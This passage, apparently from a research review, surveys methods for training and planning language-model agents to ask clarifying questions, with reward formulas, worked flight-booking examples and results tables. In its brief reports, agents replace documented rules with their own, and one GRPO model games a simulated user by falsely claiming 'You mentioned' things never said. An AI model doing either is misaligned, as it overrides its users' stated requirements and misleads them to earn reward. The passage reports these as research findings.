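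Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* lists the most common reasons for these pauses as offering a choice between approaches (35 per cent), gathering diagnostic information (21 per cent) and clarifying a vague request (only 13 per cent). If those shares also hold for the most complex goals, Claude Code clarifies a vague request in about 2 per cent of turns there and offers a choice in about 6 per cent. When people interrupted the agent, 32 per cent did so to supply missing technical context. The agent may have needed to ask in some of those cases, but the study doesn't report how many of the agent's guesses were right.

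### When developers want fewer questions

A low asking rate can be deliberate. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, the public guidelines for its models, OpenAI told the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. In most cases, the assistant was to attempt the task and mention what further information would help. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic wants the model to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but notes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time during a long autonomous task. It suggests that the model keep working and make choices that are clear and reversible. Both policies follow the reasoning of the flight example, in which booking first is better when the user can easily correct a mistake.

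However, both companies want their models to ask sometimes. According to Darwin, Anthropic trains Claude to recognise its own uncertainty and ask for help. More than half of the questions in the web experiment were about things the user had already said. The published rules also can't justify these questions, except where the user wanted to confirm.

Sometimes the agent can find the missing information without asking the user. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 real sessions with coding agents. In 56 per cent of them, the first request left out something the work turned out to need. But by studying the project, the agent could have inferred 52 per cent of the useful requirements that users added later. For those requirements, inspecting the project would have been better than asking a question.

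Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the project contains evidence of every requirement missing from the instructions. Eight leading models still did far worse with these partial instructions than with complete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's first-attempt success rate, for example, was 10.9 per cent, compared with 64.1 per cent with complete instructions. In a review of 100 failed runs, some by weaker models, only 5 failed mainly because the agent didn't run the decisive test. In 21, a test showed the problem but the agent never fixed it, and in 25 the agent replaced a documented rule with one of its own. These agents did seek information but often misused it, as Zou and colleagues' models did with users' replies.

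### Behaviour and its cause

These measurements describe finished products, whose behaviour also reflects the examples they imitated, the preference data, the instructions they receive and the harness, so they don't show that policy-gradient training made a model ask less. A model may also fail to ask because it didn't notice that anything was missing. The rise in HiL-Bench scores shows that large models can get better at asking, but not what the developers changed. Some developers may have trained on similar tasks, since two thirds of the benchmark is public.

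To isolate the effect of policy-gradient training, a developer would have to test the same model immediately before and after it, with the same harness and instructions. The test would need both complete and incomplete requests, because a model that asks less after training may only have stopped asking needless questions.

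## Changing the reward so that questions earn credit

If a model learns to ask clarifying questions once they earn credit, then its training algorithm could already learn this behaviour, and the problem was the training signal. Several research groups ran versions of this test in 2026, keeping GRPO or a close variant but changing the reward or how training divides credit among the turns of a conversation.

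The two-parameter assistant shows what to expect. Its log-odds of asking change in proportion to q − c − 1/2, the net value of a question under its current policy. If every question also earns a bonus w, this becomes

q − c − 1/2 + w

At q = 0.5 and c = 0.05, a question loses 0.05 without the bonus and gains 0.25 with a bonus of 0.3. With the bonus, an assistant that starts with a 5 per cent chance of asking reaches 50 per cent after about 65 updates instead of about 150, because it practises using replies much sooner.

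The same bonus can also train an assistant to ask questions that leave the user worse off. Suppose nine users in ten want the 7:10, and the burden of answering a question counts as 0.3. Even an assistant that uses every reply perfectly earns 0.7 by asking and 0.9 by booking the 7:10 at once. The bonus raises the reward for asking to 1.0, so training now favours asking. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reward only useful questions.

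### Rewarding replies that change the next action

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, reward a question if the reply affects what the agent does next. For each token of the next action, they compute

log π(token | conversation with the reply) − log π(token | conversation with the reply hidden)

and average the result over the action. To hide the reply, they replace it with the words "No information found". This takes extra computation but no extra conversations.

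Suppose the assistant always books the 7:10 after hearing "the early one", and would have booked it half the time without the reply. If the booking is treated as a single token, the question earns log 2, or 0.69. A question earns nothing if the assistant ignores replies, an average of 0.02 if it follows them 60 per cent of the time, and 0.19 if it follows them 80 per cent of the time. The signal is therefore weakest for an assistant that has barely begun to use replies, which is the one that most needs help. This reward also doesn't check that the action is right, so an assistant that always books the opposite flight earns 0.69 too.

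InfoPO relies on the final reward to correct such mistakes. It combines the two signals as

outcome advantage + β × gate × information advantage

where gate = 1/(1 + e^(s/T)), s is the standard deviation of the final rewards in the group, and β and T are constants. If every rollout in a group gets the same final reward, the outcome advantage is zero and the gate is at its maximum of 1/2. That happened in 31 to 81 per cent of groups early in training, depending on the model and the tasks. As the final rewards in a group spread out, the gate closes and task success has more influence.

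Kong and colleagues tested InfoPO on three sets of multi-turn tasks, including travel planning, programming with a partner and customer service. The table gives the average of 13 scores. The comparison methods are other versions of GRPO that lack the information reward.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best rival method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |
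| InfoPO without the gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Information reward only | 0.312 | 0.319 |

With the information reward alone, the smaller model ended up slightly worse than before training. Removing the gate erased nearly all of InfoPO's lead over the best competing method and made generic, open-ended questions much more frequent. The gate doesn't separate generic questions from targeted ones, but it limits how much reward a generic question can earn when the final rewards differ between rollouts. With the gate, 59 per cent of the turns with the highest information rewards were targeted questions and 12 per cent were generic.

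On two of the three sets of tasks, the number of turns per conversation rose early in training with InfoPO and later fell. With one of the rival methods, it fell from the start, and the agent often acted before it had enough information. The two-parameter model predicts this pattern if outcome rewards at first discourage asking.

Other groups' results with InfoPO are less impressive. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with plain GRPO and with InfoPO. InfoPO did better in six of ten tests and worse in four, including travel planning, where it scored 35 per cent and GRPO scored 42. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on booking tasks. InfoPO was ahead in four of six comparisons, but only one lead was larger than the 6-point spread between repeated runs of a single set-up.

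### When no rollout contains a question

An information reward can't strengthen a question that the model never asks. Li and colleagues had this problem with CIGAsk, their method for training a model to clarify questions about financial reports and other texts. As described earlier, the version that learned from the final answer alone rarely asked for clarification.

CIGAsk rewards each question by

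0.3 × [log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)]

A frozen copy of the starting model supplies the probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the right flight from 1/2 to 1, the question earns 0.21. A question can earn this even if the model in training then misuses the reply, as long as the frozen copy could have used it.

With five rollouts per request and a 5 per cent chance of asking in each, 77 per cent of groups contain no question and so no information reward. Li and colleagues therefore added a bonus based on labels in the dataset. A rollout gets +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and −0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear request directly.

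The bonus helps only if at least one rollout happens to ask a question. If none of the five rollouts asks about an ambiguous request, they all get −0.3, and the penalty disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. But when a rare question does appear, the bonus makes it count for much more. If one rollout asks and all five answers are equally good, that rollout gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5 each. Without the bonus, every advantage would be zero.

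The table shows what each part added for a model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is an F1 score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward added to the final score | Accuracy | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Information reward | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The same algorithm, applied to the same starting model, produced ten times as many questions on ambiguous requests when it received both extra rewards. Most of the increase came from the bonus, which relies on developers labelling the requests that call for a question. The information reward needs no such labels, and by itself it only doubled the asking rate. (Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows may be chance.)

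Asking more often does not necessarily help. A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, asked about as often when trained with the bonus alone as it did when trained with both the bonus and the information reward. But with the bonus alone, the accuracy of its answers after a question fell almost to zero, because it had learned to ask questions without learning to ask for information it could use.

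Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, use a stronger model to write the questions, so training doesn't depend on the weaker model asking by chance. The stronger model has access to the information missing from a request and writes several candidate questions for each point in a conversation. Each candidate gets a score for the details it brings out immediately plus the estimated quality of the eventual answer. The model in training then learns to imitate the candidates, giving more weight to those with higher scores. After training, it asked about more than 88 per cent of vague requests, without asking too often about complete ones. Because the stronger model supplied the questions, the result doesn't show that a policy gradient would have found them.

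### Information that decides nothing

A reward for information about the user can favour a useless question. In Huang and colleagues' example, the choice is between two flights on the same airline, so knowing the user's favourite airline doesn't help. Suppose the user is equally likely to prefer any of eight airlines, and has a 50% chance of having a meeting that rules out the later flight. Learning the favourite airline removes 3 bits of uncertainty about the user, while learning about the meeting removes only 1, so the airline question would earn three times as much reward.

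Whether a method makes this mistake depends on what the information it rewards is about. CIGAsk would give the airline question no reward, because the reply leaves the probability of the correct booking unchanged. InfoPO would also give it no reward if the agent's next action were the booking. But if the next action were a follow-up question about the airline, the reply would have changed that action, and the first question would earn a reward.

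Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, are more exposed to the problem. They measure how much an exchange raises the probability of a written description of the user's whole goal:

average of log P(goal token | conversation, question, reply) − average of log P(goal token | conversation)

If the description mentions a favourite airline, the airline question gets credit.

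Even so, their reward reduced the number of questions. They trained a separate small model to interrupt a customer-service agent with questions when one of the agent's tool calls revealed that something was missing. The agent completed 15.4 per cent of tasks without this helper and 14.9 per cent with the untrained helper, which asked 4.2 questions per task. After training, the helper asked 1.3 questions per task and the agent completed 17.8 per cent. The untrained helper had evidently been asking many useless questions. Deng and colleagues did not train a version on final success alone, so the experiment can't show what the helper would have learned from outcome rewards.

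They also found that the simulated user has to be strict. If it reveals the goal in reply to any question, even a vague question earns a high reward, and training does not push the model toward better ones. They trained with a simulated user that gave details only when asked specific, relevant questions.

### Asking for what matters and what users know

A question can also fail because the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) accounted for this in CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads an incomplete bug report and writes questions for the person who filed it. A separate coding agent then receives the replies and tries to fix the bug.

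The reward for a set of questions is

(non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance) / 4

Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer. Diversity is the share that aren't near-copies of one another or of questions asked about other reports. Answerability is the share whose answers appear in the original, complete report. Relevance weights each question by the kind of information it requests. Sets of questions that score below one half on non-redundancy or diversity get no reward, which stops the model from earning easy reward by asking for information it already has.

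To set the relevance weights, Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran the coding agent on 700 reports with different details removed, and estimated how strongly each kind of detail was associated with success. Error messages got the highest weight, 0.34, and descriptions of the expected behaviour got 0.11. The estimates overlapped too much to establish a firm ranking.

They trained CLARITI by imitation and then with GRPO, and tested it on 250 incomplete reports.

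| Questions written by | Faults fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Nobody, but the report is complete | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI fixed about as many faults as GPT-5 while asking 41 per cent fewer questions. It fixed three more out of 250, which is too few to call it better. It asked about error messages in 26 per cent of its questions, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-5.

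The full version leads the one without the relevance reward by 12 faults, though some of that gap could be chance. The version without the answerability reward trails the full version by 31, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37 to 34 per cent, so it isn't clear why the results became so much worse.

CLARITI's reward never depended on whether the coding agent fixed the fault. Vijayvargiya and colleagues considered such a reward too compute-intensive, because each set of questions would have needed its own attempt by the coding agent, with up to 30 steps. The study therefore has no outcome-only baseline. It does show that GRPO can greatly improve a model's questions when they earn credit directly and another agent uses the replies, which removes two of the usual difficulties.

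### Asking and proceeding from the same point

CLEAT, Huang and colleagues' method, rewards nothing except success at the task. What it changes is the set of rollouts that training compares. As described earlier, it runs the agent from the same point in a conversation with and without a chosen question. It holds the user's hidden goal fixed, and an agent that proceeds without the chosen question may still ask others of its own. The question's estimated value under the current policy is

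average reward after asking − average reward after proceeding

For the airline question, this is about zero. CLEAT also uses the average reward after proceeding as the baseline for each rollout's advantage. A second, smaller model, the controller, learns to predict the value of each question, and training uses its predictions to choose which questions to try next.

The controller tries some questions more often than the agent would ask them, so CLEAT gives those rollouts less weight. Huang and colleagues prove that this correction keeps the average update the same as under ordinary sampling, apart from the effects of clipping and the KL penalty. CLEAT therefore tests whether plain GRPO has the right objective but too few useful comparisons. If an assistant asks 5 per cent of the time, 100 ordinary rollouts contain about five with a question and 95 without. Splitting the 100 evenly reduces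 the variance of the measured difference between the two groups to about a fifth. Starting all the continuations from the same point also removes the noise from earlier steps.

The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-4B, as percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7 | 42.3 | 63.7 |
| Airline customer service | 23.8 | 24.3 | 35.0 |
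| Telecom customer service | 20.0 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| Answering requests with missing information | 38.7 | 39.7 | 48.4 |
| Judging whether a request needs a question | 65.7 | 66.1 | 84.0 |

GRPO made the model much better at travel planning but hardly changed its judgement of when to ask. CLEAT improved both. It had the highest average in all ten tests, but its lead over GRPO was too small to mean much in some, such as telecom customer service.

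Some of the gain could come from CLEAT's other parts. CLEAT chooses from a prepared list of topics, and a fixed component turns the chosen topic into a question. In testing, the controller also decides when to ask. Switching it off at that stage lowered the scores by 0.4 to 6.1 points, but the agent still scored 59.5 per cent on travel planning, so most of the improvement there came from the agent itself. With a larger model and the same number of continuations for both methods, CLEAT beat GRPO by about 2 points in answering incomplete requests.

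Huang and colleagues also tried using information gain instead of estimated value to choose which questions to try. Two of the six scores were then lower than with no guidance at all, by 3.3 points for airline service and 2.0 for telecom. Guidance by estimated value did better than both alternatives on all six. In another experiment, they stopped updating the controller after its initial training. This lowered every score by between 1.3 and 6.7 points, evidently because an estimate of a question's value goes out of date as the agent learns.

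CLEAT requires developers to replay a conversation from the same point with the same user, which is easy with a simulator but hard with real people. SWEET-RL, a method from 2025, instead trains a critic, a model that scores the agent's individual turns. According to Bao and colleagues, the critic is given the reference solution, which the agent doesn't have. An ordinary value function has to infer from the conversation which flight the user wants before it can estimate how well the conversation is going. A critic that has the answer can more easily assess whether a question is leading towards the right booking. The agent doesn't need the critic after training. AReW, the method that Zou and colleagues used to shift credit between turns, also relies on facts available only in training.

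### More questions without more success

Bao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that asking more isn't enough. They trained agents to make bookings for a simulated customer, and then garbled what the customer said. Before each reply reached the agent, every sentence in it had a 40 per cent chance of being replaced by a marker for inaudible speech.

Instructing the agents to ask the customer to repeat anything incomplete made them ask five times as often after a garbled reply. The untrained model's success rate rose by 1.9 points and a trained model's fell by 1.2, both within the range of chance. By comparison, reinforcement learning had raised success by 16.8 points.

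They copied 150 conversations at points where the customer's reply seemed to have lost something important, then continued each copy in several ways to see whether any question would have helped.

| Change | Gain in reward, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Restore the lost words | 11.0 |
| Ask the customer to repeat, once, at that point | 4.5 |
| Ask whenever anything is inaudible | 1.3 |
| Tell the agent which booking details are missing | 1.5 |

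Asking one question at the right moment recovered 41 per cent of the loss, while asking every time recovered 12 per cent. Bao and colleagues later found that they had mislabelled some of the points. Among the 105 correctly labelled points, a single question recovered 25 per cent. Even an agent that knew what was missing often failed to act on it.

They also tried rewarding the agents for repairing gaps. One version added 0.1 to the reward of any rollout with a repair, such as a request for missing information. A stricter version gave the bonus only if the repair recovered something that had been lost. After 40 more training steps, neither bonus had changed how often the agents made repairs or succeeded.

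One problem was that the bonus seldom affected the comparison between rollouts. The looser bonus changed the signal in 6.6 per cent of groups and the stricter one in 1.9 per cent. The looser version also misdirected 36 per cent of its bonuses to routine questions just after the customer's opening message. CIGAsk's bonus worked much better, probably because the rewards for the two kinds of rollout differed by 0.6 on every ambiguous request, rather than by 0.1 in a few groups.

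These experiments have limited bearing on ordinary clarifying questions. The customer had already given the information, and the marker showed the agent that something was missing, whereas an incomplete request often has no such sign. In a similar test on customer-service tasks, a trained agent already asked 76 per cent of the time when it was missing an order number or other identifier, so agents like it have little to gain from asking more.

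What did help was more precise credit. In STAGPO, Bao and colleagues' own method, the agent writes a note before each action, recording what it knows, what is missing and what it last tried. Training then compares turns from different rollouts whose notes describe the same situation. The advantage of a turn becomes

A + (G − Ḡ)/σ

where A is GRPO's usual advantage, G is the final reward discounted by the number of turns still to come, Ḡ is the average of G over the matching turns, and σ is the standard deviation of the final rewards in the group. A turn gets extra credit if it led to a better or faster result than other actions in the same situation.

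With garbled replies, the smaller of the two models succeeded 76.8 per cent of the time after STAGPO and 62.5 per cent after GRPO from the same starting point. When the model wrote the notes but training did not use them for comparison, the success rate was 60.1 per cent, so the benefit came from using the notes to assign credit. But STAGPO first needed a short round of imitation training. Without it, the success rate was 67.1 per cent, lower than the 72.0 per cent that GRPO reached from the original model.

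### Knowing when to stop

Extra rewards can also make a model ask unnecessarily. CIGAsk's full version asked questions on 26 per cent of clear requests, up from 3.5 per cent without the extra rewards. Only 16 per cent of requests in its main dataset are ambiguous, so out of 100 requests it would question roughly 22 clear ones and only 14 ambiguous ones. The DREAM-inspired clinical model described earlier also asked more questions than the best policy.

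In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured over-asking directly. They trained a model to find evidence for difficult factual questions through a series of search queries. The training used DPO, not a policy gradient, and favoured queries that led to the required evidence sooner. Because they knew which evidence each question needed, they could check whether the model stopped searching once it had everything.

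On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer, the trained model stopped querying at only 43 per cent of the points where it already had all the evidence. If that rate stayed constant, it would send an average of 1.3 unnecessary queries per question. The training did not cause this over-asking, since the same model stopped only 15 per cent of the time when it was given instructions without the training.

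The stopping rate depended on which comparisons the training data contained. After training only on pairs of queries, the model stopped 99 per cent of the time when it had all the evidence, but also 14 per cent of the time when evidence was missing. Levy and colleagues then added pairs that ranked asking above stopping when evidence was missing. This cut premature stops to 6 per cent but also produced the 43 per cent figure, apparently because the added pairs always favoured asking and the model applied that preference too widely. On another dataset, StrategyQA, the final model still often stopped too early.

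Finding more evidence didn't clearly lead to better answers either. On MuSiQue, the trained model found 91 per cent of the required evidence, compared with 82 per cent for the instructed one, but the improvement in its answers could have been due to chance. The training helped more in a simulated shop, where the model completed about a third of tasks, up from about an eighth, while asking fewer questions.

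### Where the fault lies

These results are evidence that policy gradients can learn to ask. They also show that leaving later benefits out of the reward, which double-turn preferences and CollabLLM addressed, doesn't fully explain why models fail to learn when to ask. In the CIGAsk and CLEAT experiments, the outcome-only models were rewarded for the final answer, so their reward already included any benefit from a question. They still asked rarely or judged poorly when to ask.

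CLEAT is the strongest evidence about what goes wrong, because it changes neither the reward nor, apart from the exceptions already mentioned, the average update. Its success suggests that plain GRPO had the right target but sampled too few informative comparisons between asking and proceeding. The slowness of the exact gradient can't be the main obstacle on those tasks, since CLEAT's average update would be just as slow. CIGAsk and DialogGRPO, the method in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, are weaker evidence on this point, because their learners got information from labels or a stronger model about when or what to ask, and the final reward doesn't contain that information.

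Bao and colleagues' instruction and CIGAsk's bonus for the smaller model both produced plenty of questions, but neither improved results. If a low asking rate were the only problem, both should have worked. Their failure suggests that the problem also lies in how the agent uses replies. Extra credit for asking seems to help only if it depends on what the reply makes possible, and if the agent, or another agent working with it, can use that reply.

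None of these experiments shows how often a model should ask questions. Most of the rewards include little or no penalty for taking up the user's time, and nearly all the users were simulated. An increase in asking therefore shows that training can change how often a model asks, but not that it asked too rarely before.

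## Adding an explicit belief and planning

An assistant can work out the value of a question without learning it from rewards. It keeps probabilities for what the user might want, predicts the reply to each possible question, and asks when the expected improvement in its decision exceeds the burden on the user. It can do this even if it has never asked a question before, whereas the two-parameter assistant had to ask to find out whether asking increased its reward.

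### One step with three flights

Suppose a third morning flight leaves at 9:00, and the assistant gives a probability of 0.5 to the 7:10, 0.3 to the 9:00 and 0.2 to the 10:40. A right booking is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and nobody can change a booking afterwards. The assistant considers two questions: "Do you want the earliest flight?" and "Do you want the latest flight?" (A real assistant would probably list all three times, but yes-or-no questions make the comparison easier to follow.)

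| Question | Reply | Chance of this reply | Belief in 7:10 / 9:00 / 10:40 | Chance that the best booking is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest? | Yes | 0.5 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 |
| Earliest? | No | 0.5 | 0 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Latest? | Yes | 0.2 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 1 |
| Latest? | No | 0.8 | 0.625 / 0.375 / 0 | 0.625 |

Booking the 7:10 at once has an expected reward of 0.5. Asking about the earliest flight first raises it to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and asking about the latest raises it to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7. If we deduct 0.1 for the user's effort in answering, these fall to 0.7 and 0.6, so the assistant asks about the earliest flight. If the user says no, booking the 9:00 has an expected reward of 0.6, while asking one more question has 0.9 after the same deduction, so the assistant asks again.

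Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that if an agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule and then picks the best of a fixed set of actions, a reply can't lower its expected reward, leaving aside any penalty for asking. The planner in the example works this way, but an inaccurate belief can lead it to choose badly.

### When a wrong action draws a correction

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, makes this comparison with language models. For an ambiguous factual question, a model proposes five possible intents, weights them, and writes five candidate questions. It then simulates the user's reply to each question under each intent, and estimates how good its final answer would be after each reply. The user's reading and writing carry no penalty up to a word budget that the user sets. Above that budget, the penalty for a message rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the budget.

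REVOIR also accounts for what the assistant would learn from a correction. Suppose the user can correct a wrong booking by naming the right flight, and this subtracts 0.1 from the value. Booking the 7:10 at once is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.95. Asking about the earliest flight before booking is worth 0.88, even if a later correction is allowed. The assistant should now book at once, whereas asking first was better when the booking was final.

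Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested both situations on 380 cases built from 200 ambiguous questions, with a language model simulating the user. The table gives some results for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores run from 0 to 1, and an assistant that had seen the right answer scored 0.62.

| Method | Questions, answer final | Score | Questions and corrections, answer correctable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
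| Model reasons and decides for itself | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |

With this model, REVOIR's main benefit was asking fewer questions. At the smallest budget, it asked about half as many as the model that decided for itself, and its answers were about as good. When users could correct answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions at every budget, while the other methods asked more. When GPT-5.4-mini, a newer reasoning model, decided for itself, it instead asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was above the "low" setting, and its answers were worse than REVOIR's.

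The second test was a simulated kitchen in which the assistant had to cook while respecting a user's hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. That model learned from preference pairs, so the result doesn't compare planning with policy-gradient training.

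### A comparison with GRPO

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison. Its assistant can ask a new user five questions to learn how they like explanations written, and then answers a problem in medicine, mathematics, social reasoning or common sense. The questions can cover 15 criteria, such as humour or formal definitions, but most users care about only two to four.

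The method, CAPE, first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. If a user rejects a conversational tone, for example, CAPE raises its estimate that the user wants formal definitions and may ask about those next. Its belief model is a set of linear regressions with about 12,000 parameters in total. CAPE is compared with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained using GRPO, with one reward at the end for how well the answer suited the user.

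In the table, an answer written with no knowledge of the user scores 0, and an answer written from the user's full profile (the "oracle") scores 100. The last two columns show how often two users who gave different replies to the same question got different next questions.

| Problems | Assume the average user, ask nothing | GRPO | CAPE | GRPO changed its next question | CAPE changed its next question |
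|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 | 21% | 49% |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 | 0% | 39% |
| Social reasoning | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 | 28% | 62% |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 | 22% | 43% |

In mathematics, the GRPO model asked every user the same questions, whatever they replied. It did much the same in one medical case, where eight users with different preferences all got the same first three questions, about hands-on checks, storytelling and error prevention. Only one of the eight had any of these among their listed preferences. These fixed questions resemble self-locking, but the experiment can't show whether GRPO makes a model ask less, because every method had to ask five questions.

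A baseline that asks no questions and assumes every user has average preferences (the average-user column) beat GRPO in three of the four areas. Much of GRPO's deficit in social reasoning and common sense therefore comes from not having learned what users typically want. CAPE led this baseline by 4 to 6 points, which is the most its questions could have contributed, and led GRPO by 4 to 23 points.

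Bose and colleagues caution that they compared two kinds of supervision, not two ways of choosing questions. CAPE learned from a separate label for every preference, while GRPO received one score for a whole conversation. They propose a cleaner test that would keep the belief model fixed and use reinforcement learning only to choose the questions, with a reward after each question for the information it brought. Nobody appears to have run this test. The simulated robot had an exactly correct belief and still failed without an exploration bonus, which suggests that the reward for each question could matter as much as the belief.

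Bose and colleagues also argue that the number of conversations reinforcement learning needs grows exponentially with the number of questions. An assistant that asks about five of 20 criteria, one at a time, has about 1.9 million possible sequences to choose from. But the argument assumes the learner must try a large share of these sequences, and a language model can apply what it learns from one question to similar ones.

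### Choosing questions by expected information

Other planners score a question by its expected information gain and leave the reward for the task out of the calculation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that this is a special case of their method, in which the reward is certainty about the user. (Information-directed sampling, described earlier, weighs the same quantity against the immediate loss.) Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, calculate it as

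H(reply) − average over intents of H(reply | intent)

where H is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. In the three-flight example, the intent fixes the reply, so the second term is zero. The question about the earliest flight gains 1 bit and the one about the latest gains 0.72. The second term matters when a reply would be hard to predict even for someone who knew the intent. A stranger's favourite ice cream is very uncertain, but asking about it tells a film recommender nothing.

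Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on Twenty Questions. At each turn, a language model lists about 15 things the answer could be. The method discards any that conflict with earlier replies and scores 15 candidate questions against those that remain. The table gives the percentage of games that GPT-4o won.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
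| Asked directly | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Reasoned first, then asked | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Scored questions, without discarding conflicting guesses | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| Discarded conflicting guesses, then chose a question by its own judgement | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Discarded conflicting guesses and scored questions | 93 | 86 | 64 |

On animals and things, careful scoring with a bad belief did worse than no scoring. The models' unfiltered beliefs were often poor. In one game, GPT-4o-mini proposed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks even after learning that the person was male.

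Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, studied a version of the game Battleship in which a player has 40 shots to find four ships on an 8 × 8 grid and may ask a partner up to 15 yes-or-no questions. Their program keeps a sample of the boards that fit the evidence so far, allowing for some wrong replies. It asks a question if the expected chance of a hit after the reply, reduced by 5 per cent, exceeds the chance of a hit now.

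With the program's help, Llama-4-Scout's targeting score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.45 to 0.78. Both then beat GPT-5, which scored 0.72 without the program. But replacing only their questions with more informative ones raised their scores by less than 0.03. Using the belief to choose shots helped more reliably, because the models couldn't turn the replies into good moves themselves. Without the program, Llama-4-Scout also tended to use up all its questions at the start of the game.

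GPT-5 gained little when the program chose its questions or its shots. The model asked roughly eight questions per game, as people did, and Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already use similar strategies internally. If so, training can produce this skill without a separate belief, though the experiment can't show which part of GPT-5's training produced it.

### What planning depends on

A planner needs a realistic model of the user. REVOIR performed well despite one kind of error, in which simulated users brushed off a fifth of its requests with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." But human annotators who reviewed the conversations accepted 10 of the 18 final answers that the simulated user had rejected. Real users might therefore correct the assistant less often than the experiment implies, and might accept more answers that miss what they meant.

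Learned policies also depend on the simulator. Bose and colleagues trained another GRPO model with a more talkative simulated user. The model learned to open its questions with "You mentioned", followed by something the user had never said, and the simulator responded as if the user had said it.

The calculations also take extra computation. At its smallest budget, REVOIR used about 10,600 tokens per case with Llama-3.1-8B, four times as many as the model that decided for itself. BED-LLM took two and a half hours to play 100 games about animals with Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 26 minutes for asking directly. The extra computation may be worthwhile when a wrong action has serious consequences. CLEAT's controller learns in advance to predict the value of each question, which avoids most of the simulation at the time of use.

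These methods look only a step or so ahead to limit computation. Grand and colleagues point out that planning exactly over beliefs is PSPACE-hard, so no known method solves large cases efficiently. The three-flight example shows how a short look-ahead can go wrong. Suppose bookings are final again and each question reduces the reward by 0.32. Asking about the earliest flight and then booking has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48, so a one-step planner books at once for an expected 0.5. But an assistant that asks a second question whenever the first reply is no will always book correctly. It asks 1.5 questions on average, so its expected reward is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52.

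REVOIR's look-ahead can also favour asking when acting first would be better. Its formula counts only one correction after an action, but counts both a reply and a correction after a question. Suppose users can correct a booking more than once, each question or correction subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and a correction says only that the booking is wrong. Under the formula, booking is worth 0.75 and asking is worth 0.88, so REVOIR would ask. But booking first and letting the user object until the flight is right is worth 0.93.

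As a remedy, Choudhury and colleagues point to earlier work on training a policy to account for the whole sequence when choosing each question. But this training brings back the credit assignment problem.

Open-ended tasks are harder still, because nobody can list everything a user might want. If the user in the example actually wants a flight at 12:15, an assistant that considers only three flights can become certain of the wrong one. The same could happen with the unstated restrictions described earlier, which agents broke. Battleship avoids this problem because Grand and colleagues could write a program that generates every legal board.

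Choudhury and colleagues tried a more open task, in which the hidden intent was a paragraph describing a user's taste in films. Their method asked five multiple-choice questions and aimed to compare at least five candidate paragraphs at a time. Its recommendations suited the simulated users better than those of a model that asked directly, but the advantage was smaller than in Twenty Questions.

In open-ended tasks, an assistant may also have a good alternative to asking. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered ambiguous questions without asking for clarification, and used more than minimal reasoning, it often covered several interpretations in one long reply. It outscored every method that asked, including REVOIR, partly because the scoring did not penalize length.

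### Search or prediction

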